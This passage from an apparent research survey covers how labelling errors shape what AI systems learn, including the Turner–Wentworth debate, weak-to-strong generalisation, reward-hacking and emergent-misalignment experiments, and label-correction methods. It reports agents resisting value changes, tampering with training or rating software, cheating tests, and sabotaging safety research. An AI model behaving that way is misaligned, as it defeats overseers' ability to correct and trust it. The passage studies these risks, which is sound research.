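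He also objected to the term "label error", because his agent does not learn by matching fixed labels. This difference affects how quickly a system learns from a mistake. A reward model compares its predictions with every label, so a wrong label changes the model most once it has learned the right answer. An agent that learns from rewards can be rewarded for approaching a fake only when it approaches one. If a simple agent approaches a fake with probability p, the average update from that reward is proportional to p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 for an agent that approaches half the time, but about 0.01 for one that approaches once in a hundred times, so the second agent learns from the mistake about 25 times more slowly.

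Wentworth's argument is therefore stronger for a reward model trained on preference pairs than for Turner's agent, at least if the agent already tends to avoid fakes. In RLHF, the policy can then learn the pattern from the reward model.

### Many concepts or one winner

Pope accepted that patterned errors would have some effect. He expected them to add new shards without replacing the diamond shard, so the agent would end up with many slightly different interpretations of "diamond". It might prefer polished diamonds to rough ones or to giant slabs, because its labellers think of diamonds as beautiful objects.

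Wentworth doubted that the intended shard would keep much influence in such a mixture. He expected training to increase a shard's weight exponentially with the number of bits it predicts correctly. An ideal statistical learner would weight competing hypotheses the same way. In the example with 1,000 labels, a pattern that saves 81 bits but takes 40 to describe would be favoured by 2⁴¹ to one, or about two trillion to one.

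Turner replied that his agent was not learning to predict labels, and that shards in people clearly don't work that way. He guessed instead that the effect of errors would grow linearly with the share of rewards that are wrong.

The two rules lead to very different agents. Suppose the agent earns 990 rewards for approaching real diamonds and ten for approaching fakes, and all the stones sparkle. If each reward adds one unit of strength to every active shard, the diamond shard ends up with 990 units and the sparkle shard with 1,000. When the agent later sees a real diamond beside a fake, it chooses the diamond, which has 1,990 units behind it from both shards, while the fake has only the sparkle shard's 1,000. Under the exponential rule, the sparkle shard could become so much stronger than the diamond shard that the agent would barely distinguish the two stones.

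Even under the linear rule, an agent that sees only a fake diamond would have 1,000 units of reason to approach it. Whether this is a problem depends on how often real diamonds are available and how hard they are to get.

Wentworth later said that his argument did not depend on the exponential rule. He listed other conditions that would be enough, including long training on varied data, a training algorithm that usually finds the best possible fit, and competition in which the strongest shard takes full control. He also argued that several imperfect shards can act together. A zirconia might activate separate shards for sparkling things, things that jewellers set in rings, and things that people call diamonds. If together they outweigh the diamond shard, they determine what the agent does when it meets a good fake.

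Turner's account also depends on the order in which the agent learns concepts. If the diamond shard forms first and reliably earns rewards, later concepts can add little reward. One commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* doubted that this would hold for large networks, because each update tends to be smaller in a larger network, so early learning should constrain later learning less. The commenter suspected that large networks generalise well because they strengthen every relevant hypothesis instead of elaborating the first one that works. That would support Pope's prediction of many overlapping concepts, but it would also make it easier for a better-fitting concept to overtake the diamond concept later.

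The commenter also noted that larger networks usually train on more data, which could restore the effect. Turner thinks that the diamond shard forms early in training, and that researchers could study its formation in much weaker systems by examining their internal representations.

### Whether the agent protects its values in time

In Turner's story, the agent eventually becomes capable enough to protect its values. It learns that certain experiences would cause training to change what it values. If it mainly values diamonds, it can predict that caring less about them would lead to fewer diamonds, so it avoids those experiences. It might decline to approach a fake diamond that it knows the trainers would reward, or tamper with the training updates directly.

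A participant in the 2022 discussion described two possible orders of events. In the first, the agent learns where its labellers make mistakes, exploits those mistakes for reward, and gradually comes to value whatever the labellers approve. In the second, the agent already endorses its value for diamonds when it discovers the mistakes. It doesn't exploit them because it sees that doing so would change that value, so the same imperfect labels that would be fatal in the first case would be harmless.

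Wentworth considered this a valid argument, but he thought the agent would more likely learn the labellers' mistakes before it learned to control its own training. Learning the mistakes is simpler and earns rewards directly, whereas controlling one's own training is a very advanced skill that training barely rewards. Another participant expected the opposite order, because an agent that keeps learning to predict its own future has to model its own decisions, and it can learn about changing values from what people write about addiction. The agent has far less information about its labellers. The first participant added that the agent might not need any special skill, because it could protect its value for diamonds mostly by continuing to pursue them.

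The harm done by rewarding an agent for a fake diamond depends partly on who can recognise the fake. If both the trainer and the agent mistake a zirconia for a diamond, the reward strengthens the agent's tendency to approach what it believes is a diamond. The designers want that tendency, so the mistake does little harm to the agent's values. The harmful case is a fake that fools the trainer but not the agent. Such cases should become more common as the agent's perception improves relative to the trainer's. An agent that recognises the fake knows enough to avoid it, but early in training it may not care enough about the difference to give up the reward.

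An agent that protects its values from change would do so whether or not they were the right ones. If it had already learned to value fakes, the designers might be unable to correct it.

### What happens when the pattern and the target diverge

Tyre asked Wentworth why slightly wrong ratings would be lethal instead of causing a small loss of value where they are wrong. Wentworth answered that a reward model can safely be a little off if it is approximately right everywhere, but he thinks that in many situations human ratings are very far from what people want. A capable agent is likely to reach situations that nobody rated during training, and it may prefer the ones where the ratings are most wrong.

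He gave three examples of what an agent might do if it had learned to pursue good ratings:

- arrange the world to look good at the few places and times that a rater would check, and use everything else for its own purposes
- lock the raters into mechanical suits that make them press the approval button
- take over the rating software and fill its database with approvals

Tyre objected that designers would penalise such behaviour in simulated tests. Wentworth replied that the agent might learn the wrong lesson from the penalties. If it puts simulated raters into suits, the real raters outside the simulation will give it a bad rating, so an agent that pursues real ratings avoids doing it. Once deployed, the agent can reach the real raters, and the same goal gives it a reason to put them into suits. He stressed that the agent would only need an accurate model of where its ratings came from,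 and wouldn't need to deceive anyone or plan for its release.

Tyre still thought that the agent might have learned an aversion to harming people before it could model the rating process, and that it might then act to preserve this aversion. Wentworth answered that an agent can be motivated both by simple urges and by goals that it pursues by searching for plans. He expected advanced systems to rely less on urges than people do, though he thought this would depend on how they became advanced. Tyre was less sure, because GPT-4 seemed fairly general to him and he guessed that it worked mostly by overlapping rules of thumb.

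A commenter on the dialogue thought this explained much of the wider disagreement. The commenter found Turner's arguments sensible for systems trained like ChatGPT, by imitation followed by human feedback on individual actions, but unconvincing for systems that search much harder for ways to achieve their goals.

Another commenter pointed out that strong optimisation of an imperfect score can still increase the true value. Suppose the score is the sum of the true value and an independent error. If both are normally distributed with the same spread, then on average half of any increase in the score is real value, however high the score goes. If the error has twice the spread, the share is one fifth. This result depends on independence, and a third commenter objected that in many real cases the error depends on the true value. A convincing fake diamond, for example, gets a large positive error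 because it is not a diamond.

Turner and Wentworth also disagreed about how much a partial success is worth. Turner said he would much rather be certain of getting 10 per cent of the accessible universe than have a 20 per cent chance of getting all of it. He thought an agent with many shards was more likely to have some that people would welcome. He compared the remaining differences to one person liking coffee and another not liking it, which doesn't make them enemies. Wentworth answered that liking coffee is a preference about what one drinks, not about what the whole world should contain. He also thought losing a single human value could be disastrous, and cited Yudkowsky's argument that a future designed without any regard for boredom would be a dystopia.

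Turner's tolerance is easy to justify for diamonds. He wanted an agent that makes a lot of diamonds, not as many as possible, so an agent that used half its resources to make zirconias could still succeed. It's much less clear that an outcome with half of what people value would be half as good as one with all of it.

### Wentworth's window

Two years before the exchange with Turner, Wentworth described in *Alignment By Default* how imperfect labels might help. He imagined a network that has learned a simple internal representation of human values from unlabelled data. The designers then train a second system on labels and give it access to that network. The labels are only a proxy for human values, but they might be so noisy that they fit those values about as well as they fit the process that produced them. The second system could then do well by using the existing representation of human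 values, without learning how the labels were made.

This requires labels that are good enough to indicate that human values are the right concept, but too noisy to reveal the details of the labelling process. Wentworth called this range a window and warned that it might not exist. He expected most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data would distinguish the two.

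He put the chance of a simple internal representation of human values at about 70 per cent, and the chance that this route would then work at 10 to 20 per cent. In the comments, he said he was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that human values themselves are.

The description-length calculation shows how such a window could arise. This example is again not Wentworth's. Suppose there are 10,000 labels. Sapphires and other gems make up 10 per cent of the examples, so these distinguish "diamond" from "gem". Another 1 per cent are zirconias that the labellers take for diamonds. On top of this, random slips reverse some share of all the labels. The table gives the number of bits by which the labels favour "diamond" over "gem", leaving the zirconias aside, and the number by which they favour a rule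 that includes the zirconias over "diamond" alone:

| Labels reversed at random | Evidence for "diamond" over "gem" | Evidence for including zirconias |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 4,690 bits | 808 bits |
| **10%** | 2,111 bits | 249 bits |
| **25%** | 700 bits | 78 bits |
| **40%** | 105 bits | 12 bits |

If "diamond" and "gem" are equally short and the zirconia pattern takes 100 bits to describe, the learner should adopt the pattern when 10 per cent of labels are reversed, but not when 25 per cent are. At 25 per cent, it would still have 700 bits of evidence that the target is diamonds rather than gems. In this example, the learner should reject the pattern but still favour diamonds over gems at reversal rates from a little over 20 per cent to somewhere above 40 per cent.

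More data moves the window. With 100,000 labels, every figure in the table is ten times as large, so even at a reversal rate of 40 per cent there would be about 120 bits of evidence for the pattern. If the pattern takes only ten bits to describe, the original 10,000 labels would be enough to detect it at every rate in the table. If labelling errors usually follow simple patterns, as Wentworth later claimed, the window is probably narrow.

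The example also shows that cleaning labels can help or harm, depending on which errors the designers remove. If they remove the random slips but leave the zirconias, the pattern becomes much easier to learn. Majority voting would have this effect if the labellers all mistook zirconias for diamonds. If the designers instead correct nine tenths of the zirconia labels, the labels favour "diamond" over the pattern. With no random slips, a rule that includes all the zirconias would get 90 labels wrong and "diamond" only ten, a difference of about 627 bits in favour of "diamond". A narrower pattern that covered just the ten remaining errors could save at most 114 bits, and it would probably take longer to describe. Deliberately adding random noise would be a poor alternative, because it also weakens the evidence for the target.

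Even with error-free labels, a model might not learn the target. When Tyre asked whether the problem would disappear if the raters knew everything, Wentworth said that it roughly would, but that one ambiguity would remain. If the ratings always matched people's happiness during training, an agent could learn to want happy people or to want ratings that indicate happy people, and the labels would fit both equally well. Which one it learned might then depend on which concept was simpler. In Turner's version, the agent could learn to want diamonds or the reward that always comes with them. He expects it to learn some desire for reward, but a weak one, because it has a concept of diamonds long before it understands how its training works.

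## Experiments on what models learn from wrong labels and from correct ones

Wentworth predicted that training would favour a concept that includes the labellers' mistakes, while Turner expected the intended concept to keep most of its influence. Researchers have studied related questions by training language models on labels with known mistakes and counting how many of them the models repeat.

### A strong student with a weak supervisor

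Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, with a small language model standing in for the people. This supervisor first learned a task from correct labels, then labelled new examples and made some mistakes. The researchers trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do, and measured how much of the gap the student closed:

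gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the copy trained on correct labels 80, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would also score 60 and recover none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40 per cent when the two models were closer in size. On the preference pairs that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent.

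The last result matters most for learned values and is the least encouraging. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the "correct" labels for that task were human preferences, which contain errors too.

Students agreed with their supervisors on more examples than the supervisors got right, so they must have copied some mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70 examples out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 80, the student must repeat at least 10 of the 30 mistakes.

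When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on the preference pairs and about 15 on the language questions, but identifying that moment required correct labels. Burns and colleagues expected that with unlimited labels, ordinary training would end in perfect imitation of the supervisor. That expectation fits Wentworth's view that more data makes a pattern of errors easier to learn, though the early rise in accuracy also fits Turner's view that the intended concept comes first.

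Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues improved the results further by adding a term to the training objective that favours confident predictions, even when these contradict the labels. This raised the typical recovery on the language questions from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent for the largest student with the smallest supervisor, mainly because the student copied fewer errors.

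Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiment may make supervision by people look easier than it is. A large model is unlikely to have learned how a small model answers questions, but a future system trained on human writing will probably have a detailed concept of what people would say, which would make human errors easier to imitate. The students' earlier training also included human answers of the required quality, which won't exist for tasks beyond human ability.

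### Why the student resists some mistakes

Later theory mostly agrees that the student improves to the extent that it fails to fit the supervisor's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) traces this idea to work from 2024, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the central inequality:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is the remaining difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder term that depends on the setting. If the supervisor's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.12 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that fits the labels exactly has no misfit, so the inequality does not guarantee that it will improve on the supervisor.

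A large misfit isn't enough, though. A student that ignored the labels and guessed would also disagree with them a lot, but the inequality would then hold only if ε were large. The 2025 paper adds that such analyses often assume the student can represent the true answer, and that they don't explain why a larger student is usually needed.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups the existing explanations of why students don't learn all of their supervisors' mistakes. The student may have more capacity than the supervisor, its training may penalise complicated solutions more heavily, or training may stop early. The paper then removes these advantages in a simple regression problem and examines how the number of examples the supervisor labels affects the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against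 training the student for too long, which matches Burns and colleagues' accuracy curves.

According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student learns. Suppose one diamond labeller makes scattered mistakes on 10 per cent of stones, and another mislabels only 5 per cent, including every zirconia. The first may be the better teacher, even though a developer choosing by accuracy would pick the second. A student can ignore scattered mistakes more easily than a simple rule such as "anything that sparkles is a diamond".

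For the same reason, theories that leave out bias may be of little use for understanding human labellers. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses supervisors and data in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer. Its remedy is to retrain the student on the examples the student is most confident about. That should help when the student is confident for good reasons, but it could reinforce a bias the student has already learned.

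### Models that give Bob the wrong answers

A model can repeat its labellers' errors and still represent the correct answer internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied this with 96 models, made by training each of eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions. They trained each one to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular systematic error when the name was Bob. In one set, the model had to say whether a sum was right. 27 + 48 = 75 was true for Alice, but for Bob the first digit of the result had to be one too high, so 27 + 48 = 85 was true.

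The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. They fitted probes to Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, where the model's own output was wrong. A probe's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's answers averaged 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts averaged 0.87. The best method for transferring from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones recovered 75 per cent of that difference, and 89 per cent when the questions did not also become harder.

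The wrong labels changed the models' answers without removing the correct answers from their internal activity. But the probes' performance was uneven, and on one set of science questions none recovered more than 47 per cent of the difference.

These models also had an advantage that the diamond agent may lack. Half of their training rewarded correct answers to the same kinds of question, which reinforced working those answers out. If every label had contained Bob's error, the models might have stopped doing this. And even if a policy's network contains the right answer, that helps little if the policy acts on the wrong one.

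### Which features a reward model picks up

Reward models learn from labels with naturally occurring errors. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) compared an open reward model before and after it was trained on the human preferences in HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 Turbo to tag each text for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the targets. The other 17, which they call spoiler features, included eloquence and a positive tone. They then estimated how many points each feature added to a text's score when the other features stayed the same.

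Before the reward model was trained on HH-RLHF, harmlessness lowered a text's score by 0.85 points. After training, it raised the score by 2.09 points. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. The human labels moved the reward model towards the target on both features, but left a preference for eloquence that the designers hadn't asked for.

The trained reward model scored the rejected response above the chosen one in 26 per cent of the pairs it had trained on. In the abstract, this figure refers to the pairs on which a language model disagreed with the human label, but in the body it is a share of the whole dataset. The 26 per cent consists of 18 per cent on which the earlier version of the model had also contradicted the human label and 8 per cent on which the earlier version had agreed with it.

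Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance", but many of the labels that the reward model failed to learn may have been mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86 per cent of the pairs that both versions of the reward model ranked as the human had, and on only 34 per cent of those that both ranked the other way. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may also share a bias. The rule for deriving GPT-4 Turbo's preference put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so it would count a correct human preference for a safe refusal as a disagreement.

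The 26 per cent can't show how many systematic errors the reward model learned, because on those it agrees with the labellers.

### Rewards for cheating

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers don't want, such as passing a software test without solving the problem. Each such reward is a false positive, the kind of error Wentworth considered most dangerous.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied how a few bad examples can start this behaviour. In their task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target number, but it can tamper with the files that state the problem and test the answer. Training rewards the model for passing the test, while the researchers check the arithmetic separately.

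They first trained eight models with these rewards alone. Only two learned to cheat, though all could use the same loophole, and the others got better at arithmetic. The researchers then collected example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as is common practice, kept those that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of the 15,599 solutions they kept had cheated. After training to imitate these examples, several of the models that had not cheated before learned to do so during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96 per cent of problems in the final evaluation, though Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever did.

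The rewards were equally faulty in both conditions, but the model's likelihood of trying to cheat differed. Turner had similarly argued that his agent can be rewarded for approaching a fake only if it approaches one. The experiment supports his argument for models that rarely try to cheat, but it also shows that a small change may be enough to make them start.

The share of bad examples mattered too. With 2,000 examples in each run, Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19 per cent when 5 per cent of the examples showed cheating, and at roughly 45 to 52 per cent when 10 or 20 per cent did. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80 per cent in every case, but more slowly with fewer bad examples. Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating learned on this task carried over to other programming problems.

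Cheating on tests might also change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to tests. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for harmful behaviour across many subjects after training on a narrow task. In November 2025, Anthropic reported this effect in a model trained in its own production coding environments. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the model learned to exploit its tests and then cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

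Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems. They made the tests incorrect, so a genuine solution would fail, and the prompt hinted at ways to cheat. Misalignment rose as the models began to cheat, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

The effect depended on how the prompt described cheating. With an added instruction that cheating was acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never cheated. The rewards were the same with and without the instruction, so they alone didn't determine what the model learned. Jose and Stastny then tried to instil the same idea earlier, with about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as useful. The resulting models described reward hacking favourably but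 became more misaligned than those trained without the documents.

Other attempts have found weaker effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced Anthropic's method with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, but acknowledged that misalignment rates were low and the error bars fairly wide. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* is a counterexample. Anthropic's study also used synthetic documents, which may account for part of the difference, though Jose and Stastny found misalignment without them.

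*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured how far a model had taken up the faulty reward in coding tasks. This measure began to rise about 45 training steps before misalignment on unrelated questions did, and it accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in misalignment across saved versions of the model. The measure may therefore be an early warning sign, but both quantities grow during training, and a third change could drive them.

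A later Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), bears more directly on whether a model learns the labelling process. The researchers trained a large model in 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model took harmful and unauthorised actions to get a better score, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Its written reasoning at those points was about satisfying the grader. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks in the same tests. The trained model still appeared aligned where there was no clear grader.

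This resembles Wentworth's agent that pursues good ratings, though only within the task at hand. Qi and colleagues found no sign that the model sought reward beyond the current episode or tried to preserve itself. They deliberately used environments with many false positives, to represent a training run whose developers had made little effort to remove them. The study shows that a high rate of exploitable errors can teach a model to seek approval from its grader, but not that a handful of mistaken labels would.

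### How much wrong data it takes

Several studies have varied the share of wrong examples to look for a threshold. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad answers. They asked the resulting models unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on health answers became mildly misaligned when 25 per cent of those answers were subtly wrong, while models trained on computer code did so only when 75 per cent of the examples were insecure.

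The researchers broke the models' internal activity into interpretable features and found one associated with morally questionable characters. This "toxic persona" feature was already noticeably more active with only 5 per cent bad data, when the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the trained models.

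Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many kinds of characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Wentworth similarly warns that a model may already have a convenient concept before it is trained on the labels. A single assumption, that a malicious adviser wrote them, would explain thousands of wrong answers on different subjects. Such an adviser would also do much more than give bad advice about cars or medicine, which may be why the effect spreads beyond the subjects in the training data.

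Reinforcement learning produced similar results. Rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers made it misaligned in many of the domains tested. But training on ordinary reward hacking in real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight without the same broad malice. Misalignment was also easy to reverse in at least one case, where about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

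In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o on code, finance, health and law datasets in which between 10 and 90 per cent of the answers were correct. They conclude that models need at least 50 per cent correct data to recover reliably. The paper is inconsistent about the effects of smaller amounts of wrong data. According to the abstract, 10 to 25 per cent badly damages performance but not moral alignment. The results section describes the effect on both as insignificant, while the discussion reports a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers. In the description of the graphs, moral misalignment becomes noticeable only above 75 per cent wrong data. Two of the three authors also work for a data vendor, which has an interest in the conclusion that clean data is essential. The 50 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence for a general limit.

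Susceptibility to emergent misalignment also varies greatly between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. On medical data, stopping training earlier would have prevented the misalignment from spreading to untruthful answers in 67 per cent of cases.

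These thresholds measure different effects. In *Countdown-Code*, 1.2 per cent was enough because reinforcement learning then rewarded the cheating that the examples had introduced. Wang and colleagues needed a far larger share of wrong answers to produce broad misalignment through imitation alone. Their wrong answers were also synthetic and deliberately bad, whereas a tired or misinformed labeller makes mistakes that don't look like the work of a malicious adviser.

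### Acceptable answers with questionable reasoning

In 2025, researchers tested whether a model could learn to cheat from examples whose final answers were all acceptable, an idea Turner had suggested. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with one incorrect test, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the incorrect one. It wrote such a special case 28 per cent of the time.

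The researchers kept only the honest solutions. A language model judged each solution, and the researchers then checked by hand and caught two or three special cases that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the instruction that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often than it had before this training. When the researchers instead trained on honest examples with the prompt that had produced them, cheating became less common.

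The same 146 examples also increased cheating in GPT-4o. They reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. But in every model, they led to more cheating than standard training did.

The reasoning before the answers is a likely cause. Half of the retained examples mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the model considered working around the incorrect test but then wrote the correct program. Training on that example makes the model more likely to consider such workarounds, as well as to write the correct program. Because the instruction that encouraged passing the tests was removed, the model learns to think about passing incorrect tests without being asked.

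Critics in the discussion that followed found this unsurprising because so many of the examples discussed the tests. Several asked for a version of the experiment with the reasoning removed, to show whether the honest programs alone had any effect. Another suggested that filtering had skewed the sample by removing the problems that were easiest to cheat on while leaving talk of cheating in the rest. The researchers replied that, with ten attempts per problem to choose from, they had often found an honest answer even when a problem was easy to cheat on. They agreed that training on answers alone would be valuable.

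The labels were "perfect" only in that they were correct about the final programs. The training also taught the model to imitate every sentence of reasoning, and nobody had approved those sentences. Similarly, an agent that always turns towards the zirconia before ending up at the diamond could get perfect labels for its destination and still learn the detour. The researchers said this mechanism was almost certainly not why leading models cheat today, and they had confirmed it only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

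### Correct labels that fit several concepts

Even labels that cover everything relevant may still fit more than one concept. If the training scenes contain no zirconias, for example, ten thousand correct labels are no better than ten as evidence for "approach diamonds" over "approach clear, sparkling stones". When a model performs well in training but pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) connects this with reward hacking, because in both cases the model improves on the available measure of success while moving away from what the designers care about.

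The labels that Mallen and colleagues used to train probes were ambiguous in this way. On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the answer the model was about to give were normally the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. Only Bob's questions could show which it had learned. Probes on the middle layers mostly detected the correct answer, while those on later layers were less predictable. All the probes were trained on the same labels, so the difference came from how each layer represented the information.

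Reward models can fail in the same way on responses unlike those in their training data. Suppose every good answer in the training pairs is accurate, long, confident and polite, every bad answer is none of these, and all the labels are correct. The reward model could score good answers two points higher than bad ones by giving both points for accuracy. But a training method that penalises large weights would give half a point for each of the four features, because this split has the smallest sum of squares. A long, confident and polite answer that is wrong would then score 1.5, and an accurate answer with none of the other three features would score 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give the wrong answer a 73 per cent probability of being preferred.

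Accuracy on similar test pairs would be perfect, so the developer would see no problem until the policy began to produce polished mistakes. Revel and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. When they rewrote texts from HH-RLHF in a more positive tone, the reward model's scores often matched human preferences less well.

Pairs in which a plain, accurate answer beats a polished, wrong one would separate the features, but human labellers often get such pairs wrong.

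## Methods for correcting labels and for learning from imperfect ones

Developers who can't prevent labelling mistakes can try to correct them afterwards, or change the training so that wrong labels do less damage. In either case it helps to know which labels are suspect. One way to find them is to compare several people's labels on the same examples.

### Estimating each labeller's accuracy from overlaps

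A majority vote counts every labeller equally, although some are better than others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each labeller's error rate when nobody knows the true answers. The method was meant for patient records, but it works wherever several people label the same items.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each label the same 100 stones as "diamond" or "not a diamond". For simplicity, assume that half the stones are diamonds and that each labeller mislabels both kinds equally often.

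| Who agrees | Stones |
|---|---|
| **All three** | 47 |
| **Anna and Ben, against Carla** | 21 |
| **Anna and Carla, against Ben** | 21 |
| **Ben and Carla, against Anna** | 11 |

The algorithm can start from the majority vote. Anna is in the majority on 89 stones and the other two on 79 each, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 89 and 79 per cent. The next step is to reconsider each stone using those estimates. On the 11 stones where Anna was outvoted, either she is right and the others are both wrong, or the reverse. The odds that she is right are

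(0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21) / (0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79) = 0.57

which is a probability of 36 per cent. After doing this for every stone, the algorithm recalculates each person's accuracy, now giving Anna 36 per cent of the credit for those 11 stones and the others 64 per cent. Then it repeats both steps with the new estimates:

| Round | Anna's accuracy | Ben's and Carla's accuracy | Chance that Anna is right when outvoted |
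|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| **2** | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| **3** | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| **Final** | 95% | 70% | 78% |

By the end, Anna's label overrides the other two. If the estimates are right, the final labels are correct for about 95 stones, compared with 89 for the majority vote. The evidence for Anna's skill is that she agrees with each of the others on 68 stones, while they agree with each other on only 58. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and it takes many more rounds to converge than the table shows.

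The full version replaces each person's single accuracy score with a table of how often they give each label for each true answer. It can therefore detect someone who recognises every diamond but misses half the fakes.

The method assumes that, given the true answer, labellers make their mistakes independently. Suppose Anna is always right, and Ben and Carla both call all 20 zirconias diamonds. Ben and Carla then agree on all 100 stones, so the algorithm estimates that they are always right and that Anna is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The method must also assume that labellers are mostly better than chance. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes versions for preference pairs that can identify a malicious labeller who reverses every answer, but reversing every labeller and every score would fit the data equally well.

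Developers now apply the same idea to automated labellers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a paper on noisy language-model judges, cites work showing that ignoring differences between judges can produce a biased estimate with confidence intervals that are too narrow.

### Flipping labels that reward models reject

Most preference pairs have only one label, so there is no second label to compare it with. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, instead compared each label with the predictions of reward models. They trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF labels, each in a different order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the result across the ten models. About 25 per cent of these averages were negative, meaning the models scored the rejected answer higher on average even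 though they had trained on the label.

To test whether those labels were wrong, they had GPT-4 label the validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16.4 per cent of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages and 95.6 per cent of the 500 with the highest. For pairs with averages near zero, where the models had no clear preference, agreement was 54.4 per cent. In one such pair, a user wants help with a running routine, and the two answers are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

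The researchers also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest averages did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths made them useful for training. In the full pipeline, the corrected reward models led to clearly better responses to harmful prompts, as judged by GPT-4, but improved responses to ordinary requests less.

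Wang, Zheng and colleagues say that flipping labels helps if developers can accurately identify which ones are wrong. This seems possible for the lowest-scoring pairs. It probably isn't possible for pairs scoring just below zero, since GPT-4 agreed with about half the labels near that point, so flipping them would introduce almost as many errors as it removed.

A larger problem is that all ten models learned from the same labellers. If most of those labellers favoured padded answers, the labels that correctly rank concise answers higher would look like mistakes, and flipping them would make the label wrong in every comparison where the concise answer is better. Training ten models instead of one doesn't help with this, because the models differ only in the order of their training data.

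### Asking people only about doubtful pairs

When the models disagree with a label, a developer could ask a person instead of flipping it automatically. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, combine the two:

1. A language model such as GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels, and the developer ranks the pairs by how strongly it agrees with each label.
3. Where agreement is strongest, the language model's labels stand. Where disagreement is strongest, the labels are reversed without asking anyone.
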